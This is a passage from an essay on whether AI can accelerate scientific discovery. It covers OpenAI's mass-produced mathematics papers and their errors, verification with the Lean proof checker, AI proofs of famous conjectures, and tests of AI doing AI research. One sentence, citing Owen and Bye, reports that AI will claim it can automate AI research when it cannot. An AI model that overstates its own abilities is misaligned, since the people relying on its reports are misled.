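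Their second argument is that AI spreads errors. Misuse of conventional machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found that none had produced a clinically useful tool. That is a failure even by Mastroianni's strong-link standard, under which hundreds of useless papers wouldn't matter if one good one got through.

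They also fear that accurate predictions will keep bad theories in use. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' movements well by adding small circles to their orbits. The Sun-centred theory replaced theirs because it explained the same movements more simply. If AI makes every existing theory predict better, scientists may have less reason to look for a new one. A reader of the essay replied that AI can also reveal structure in data, and that the hard part will be getting people to understand what it finds.

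Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting LLMs, scientists cited work that was on average 0.38 years newer and had slightly fewer citations, and they were 11.9% more likely to cite books. These effects are small, but they cast doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that AI would concentrate attention further on well-known papers.

Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, takes up the toll-booth comparison and says the real question is why the toll booth is there. Much of the delay in science comes from finding out whether a result is right and worth building on. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI could help with this, for instance by spotting errors or reproducing published analyses. AI has already made part of this work much faster in mathematics.

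### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 open problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Most results came from one prompt to one AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026).

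For a strong-link problem, failing 91% of the time is fine if attempts are cheap and somebody can recognise the successes. The attempts seem to have been cheap. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, each problem on which the model made progress would have cost about $1,100 to $11,000.

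Recognising the successes is harder. A proof is itself a weak-link problem, since one false step can ruin it however good the rest is. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

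Proof checkers automate this part of the work. An author, human or AI, writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the software tests every step against the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in theory do this by hand, but there are too many steps. AI has made it much easier to write the formal version. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own results.

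A checker can bring the illustration's selection accuracy close to 1 when the only question is whether a proof is correct. Checking more proofs takes more computing but doesn't make the checker less accurate, so a correct proof can't get lost among many plausible wrong ones. AI systems can also use the checker while they work. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems to write formal proofs as they go and automatically discard reasoning that fails the check.

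Only part of OpenAI's release had this protection. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

Even with code, someone has to make sure that the checker has verified the right theorem. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a version that says "natural numbers" is false, because a, b and c can all be zero. Lean will accept this version as a meaningful statement but reject any attempted proof. A valid proof of something other than what the paper claims is more worrying. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI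 had never said that it did. One paper claims to settle an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result in the paper.

An expert can usually check the statement quickly, since it is far shorter than the proof. But for some theorems the statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions, and people have to read those too.

Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem matters. Lean accepts any correctly proved theorem, however trivial, so an AI system could produce correct but pointless theorems forever. OpenAI largely avoided this problem by starting from open questions, so the model didn't have to judge what was interesting. Leech and colleagues assess significance separately from correctness, asking for example whether a result makes further work possible. They count at least three results of the highest theoretical interest, and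 the release covers 90 of the top 500 open problems on a list that AI ranked by importance.

Avigad and colleagues warn that a formal proof "is not worth much if nobody uses it". When the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, the mathematicians already working on the project found it easier to throw the code away than to clean it up. Avigad and colleagues found astonishing and important mathematics in OpenAI's October release, but they found most of the write-ups impenetrable. They have more praise for two earlier AI results, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, which other mathematicians understood and built on.

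So the scarce resource after the October release was the time of people who could understand the proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. But he had no doubt that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all of them, they could do many new things with those ideas, some of practical value. He added that the alternative was to let AI models do the understanding as well.

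## Whether AI can produce the rare breakthroughs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that much of the field's progress comes from a few discoveries, many of them tools such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. This is a strong-link argument, but a much more hopeful one than Mastroianni's.

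The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a broader forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind mostly because of developments in mathematics. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

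On the strong-link view, these forecasts depend on AI's best results. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Two other results from the following weeks are easier to explain.

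### The permanent of a matrix

The permanent of a square table of numbers, called a matrix, is a sum of products. Each product multiplies one entry from each row, with no two from the same column, and the sum covers every possible way of choosing them. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

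A 20-by-20 matrix has about 2.4 quintillion such products. Its determinant can be found in a few thousand steps, without adding them all up, because the minus signs allow a shortcut. The best known methods for the permanent of an n-by-n matrix take roughly 2ⁿ steps, which is about a million when n is 20 and a 31-digit number when n is 100.

In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent can't be computed efficiently. A computation is efficient in this sense if the number of additions and multiplications grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰. VP is roughly the class of formulas that can be computed this way. VNP contains VP and has the permanent among its hardest members, so the two classes differ if the permanent isn't in VP. The conjecture VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, which says that for some problems a computer can check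 a solution quickly but can't find one quickly.

Anthropic released an AI proof of Valiant's conjecture on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day. According to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic's model proved that computing the permanent takes at least 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3) steps, for some positive constant c. OpenAI's model got a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Either bound is enough to prove the conjecture because it eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Any such power nᵏ equals 2 to the power k log n, and c(log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for every k, as does the version with 5/4. But both bounds are still far below 2ⁿ, so the true difficulty of the permanent remains unknown.

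Neither model followed geometric complexity theory, mathematicians' ambitious existing plan for this problem, which uses algebraic geometry and the mathematics of symmetry. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases and settles one by diagonalisation, a way of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson calls diagonalisation "the oldest trick in the book". So the models seem to have succeeded by combining known methods in a way that people had missed for 47 years.

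Fortnow considers this the most important result of the year in his field, at least for now. Konstantin Kakaes, who writes *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, says it mostly interests complexity theorists. Aaronson's early impression was that the two companies' proofs use similar techniques. This may just mean that there is one natural way to prove the result, but it could also mean that rival AI systems tend to produce the same ideas. That would be a drawback, because strong-link science benefits from varied attempts.

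### An operator with no invariant subspace

A linear operator is a rule that turns each point of a space into another, such as a rotation or a stretch. If you rotate ordinary space about a vertical axis, points on the axis stay on it, and points on the horizontal plane through the centre stay on that plane. The axis and the plane are invariant subspaces of the rotation. Mathematicians look for such subspaces so they can break a complicated operator into simpler pieces.

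In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two), every linear operator has an invariant subspace besides the two trivial ones, the zero point and the whole space. The invariant subspace problem is whether this also holds in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions. The points of such a space are infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. The operator must be bounded, meaning it can't stretch anything by more than some fixed factor, and the subspace must be closed, meaning it contains its limit points.

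Mathematicians had got the invariant subspace problem wrong before. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts how Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in 2013 that the answer to the problem was yes. Within days someone found a gap in their proof, and they withdrew the paper. Per Enflo, who had helped show in the 1980s that the answer is no in a more general kind of space, posted a paper in 2023 arguing that it is yes in Hilbert space.

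On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspaces. An internal research model had found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it and worked with Claude on the presentation. The model linked copies of a finite block through small perturbations, made the blocks larger and larger, and took the limit. It proved by contradiction that the limit has no nontrivial invariant subspace, although every operator along the way has one.

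Nine days before finding the proof, Claude had read a construction from an October result by OpenAI. That result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which must stay invariant under an operator and also under every other operator that commutes with it (gives the same result in either order). An operator with no hyperinvariant subspaces can still have ordinary invariant ones, so OpenAI had solved an easier problem. Claude linked the blocks differently, but one company's result had still helped another company's model reach a more important one within weeks. This is some evidence that publishing many AI results can improve the best ones.

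Outsiders also understood this proof unusually quickly. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself reports that it rebuilt the Lean version and ran it through three separate proof checkers, all of which accepted it. The group also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert space, not the more general spaces Enflo had already settled. By then, the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a step-by-step explanation for human readers.

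### What these proofs leave open

These results refute the idea that AI can produce only competent, ordinary research. They also count against the "bag of words" metaphor as a guide to what LLMs can discover. Felin and Holweg's imaginary model of 1633 gave the answer found in most of the texts it was trained on. In November, OpenAI's model contradicted the majority view on matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps by the school method, and since the late 1960s researchers had been finding lower exponents. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the best possible exponent was 2. The model proved that it is 9/4, and a system that can prove its answer doesn't need past opinion to support it.

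But people had posed all of these problems, and a proof checker could test the answers, so solving them doesn't contradict Mastroianni's claim that AI can't solve poorly defined problems. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, without this ability. His reply is good if the goal is to solve problems, but weaker for mathematics as a whole, because he agrees that inventing topology or group theory mattered far more than settling any one puzzle.

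In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem that he considers his second-best result but finds "shockingly easy to prove". The hard part was deciding how to set things up, and once the preliminaries are right, the proof takes a few pages. If his case is typical, an AI system could become superhuman at proving theorems and still miss much of what mathematicians value.

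It is also much harder to tell whether someone has set things up well. In an interview with Patel, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. Copernicus published his Sun-centred system in 1543, and Galileo's trial came 90 years later. A developer can't easily train a model on a reward that takes 90 years to arrive. AI may still be able to have such ideas, but we might not know for some time if it had.

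Some mathematicians think people should keep choosing the problems whether or not AI could do it. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that mathematicians should ask what they want to happen to mathematics, because asking only what will happen makes them spectators. This is a reason for people to keep that role, but it isn't evidence about what AI can do.

P versus NP may provide a better test. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he believes it needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. A proof still would not show that AI can choose good questions, because the problem is already precisely stated. In December, after the other proofs, Fortnow still told readers not to expect one soon, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Aaronson is less sure.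 He had never expected a proof that the matrix multiplication exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than P ≠ NP, and AI has now found one. Fortnow also admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and that he failed to imagine it would soon find the proofs itself. Fortnow's and Aaronson's track record is a reason not to put much weight on confident predictions in either direction.

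### Open-ended research

Patel argues that the gap matters less in AI research than in mathematics. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can measure both. He thinks many advances come from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring areas, which current models do well. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already identified its central ingredient.

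Experiments so far give only limited support to the idea that AI can produce rare breakthroughs. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Of the two models tested, one achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, even though they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. Owen and Bye (2026) conclude in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D, but will claim that it can.

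Success in this test was measurable, so the usual explanation, that AI does badly where nobody can score the result, doesn't quite fit. The cost of each check may matter more. A model working on a proof can test thousands of steps cheaply in Lean, but here testing an idea meant paying for a training run. However, the comparison was with a single human method, chosen because it had worked. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched it either.

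Kirgis and colleagues came closer to ordinary research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by giving agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but how the agents failed is informative because people had expected the engineering to be the slow part.

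Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that the two leading models scored an average of 65% against the standards they apply to people. The newer models that the group tested in November struggled to pick out the key findings. This is close to what Mastroianni means by a lack of taste. It would be a serious weakness in a strong-link science, where a researcher who overlooks the one important finding loses most of the work's value.

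### Strong links across projects, weak links within them

A field can be a strong-link problem even if every project in it is a weak-link problem. Medicine gains a great deal from one excellent new drug, and a hundred abandoned ones do it little harm. But to produce that drug, a team needs a good target, a molecule that works, a safe dose and a sound trial, and the project can fail if any of these is missing.

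The economist Michael Kremer described work of this kind in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product's value depends on how well people do each task, multiplied together. If AI does nine of a project's ten steps perfectly but gets the tenth right only one time in ten, only one project in ten succeeds. This might be fine for the field, since 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. But if the tenth step is recognising which result matters, more attempts wouldn't help, because the successes would go unnoticed.

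Bottlenecks also limit speed. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that when tasks can't replace one another, the essential tasks that are hard to improve hold back growth, however fast the others get. If a share f of a project's time goes to work AI can't speed up, and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole project goes 1/(f + (1 − f)/s) times as fast as before.

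| Share of time AI can't speed up | Speed-up if the rest goes 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |

If experiments that AI can't speed up take half of a project's time, even an infinitely fast AI doing everything else can make the project at most twice as fast. Once AI makes the other half ten times faster, experiments take up 91% of the remaining time, so further improvement in AI's reasoning saves little more time. Amodei's forecast amounts to a tenfold speed-up. If that had to come entirely from faster projects, the work that AI can't speed up could take no more than a tenth of a project's original time.

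### Whether AI can get round the experiments

The limit assumes that scientists keep doing the same experiments, and AI might make some of them unnecessary. If it could replace half the experiments in the first row of the table with reliable predictions, the project's maximum speed-up would rise to four. AlphaFold has done something like this for protein structures, many of which people used to work out slowly in the laboratory. But Hill and Stein saw no shift yet in early drug development, as one would expect if finding the structure was only one of several slow steps.

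AI research is the most favourable case, because its experiments run on computers and AI can help design, write and run them. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, calculated that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

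This is substantial evidence that bottlenecks won't stop AI from speeding up research, at least in this field, but it is weaker evidence about breakthroughs. Capabilities can rise through many modest improvements, and Patel says that the last decade and a half of progress in deep learning has needed little new theory. AI research may therefore depend less on its best ideas than the sciences Mastroianni has in mind do. Patel's forecast that AI will match experts in every field also assumes that progress in a field where experiments are computer programs will carry over to fields where they involve cells or patients.

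AI could speed up biology a great deal without making experiments faster, if it got better at choosing which ones to run. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however well it is designed. But suppose only one in ten of the drugs that enter such trials works. An AI system that could identify those drugs in advance would give medicine ten times as many useful drugs from the same number of trials, provided there were enough good candidates to fill them. To do this, it would have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing in a field where results take years.
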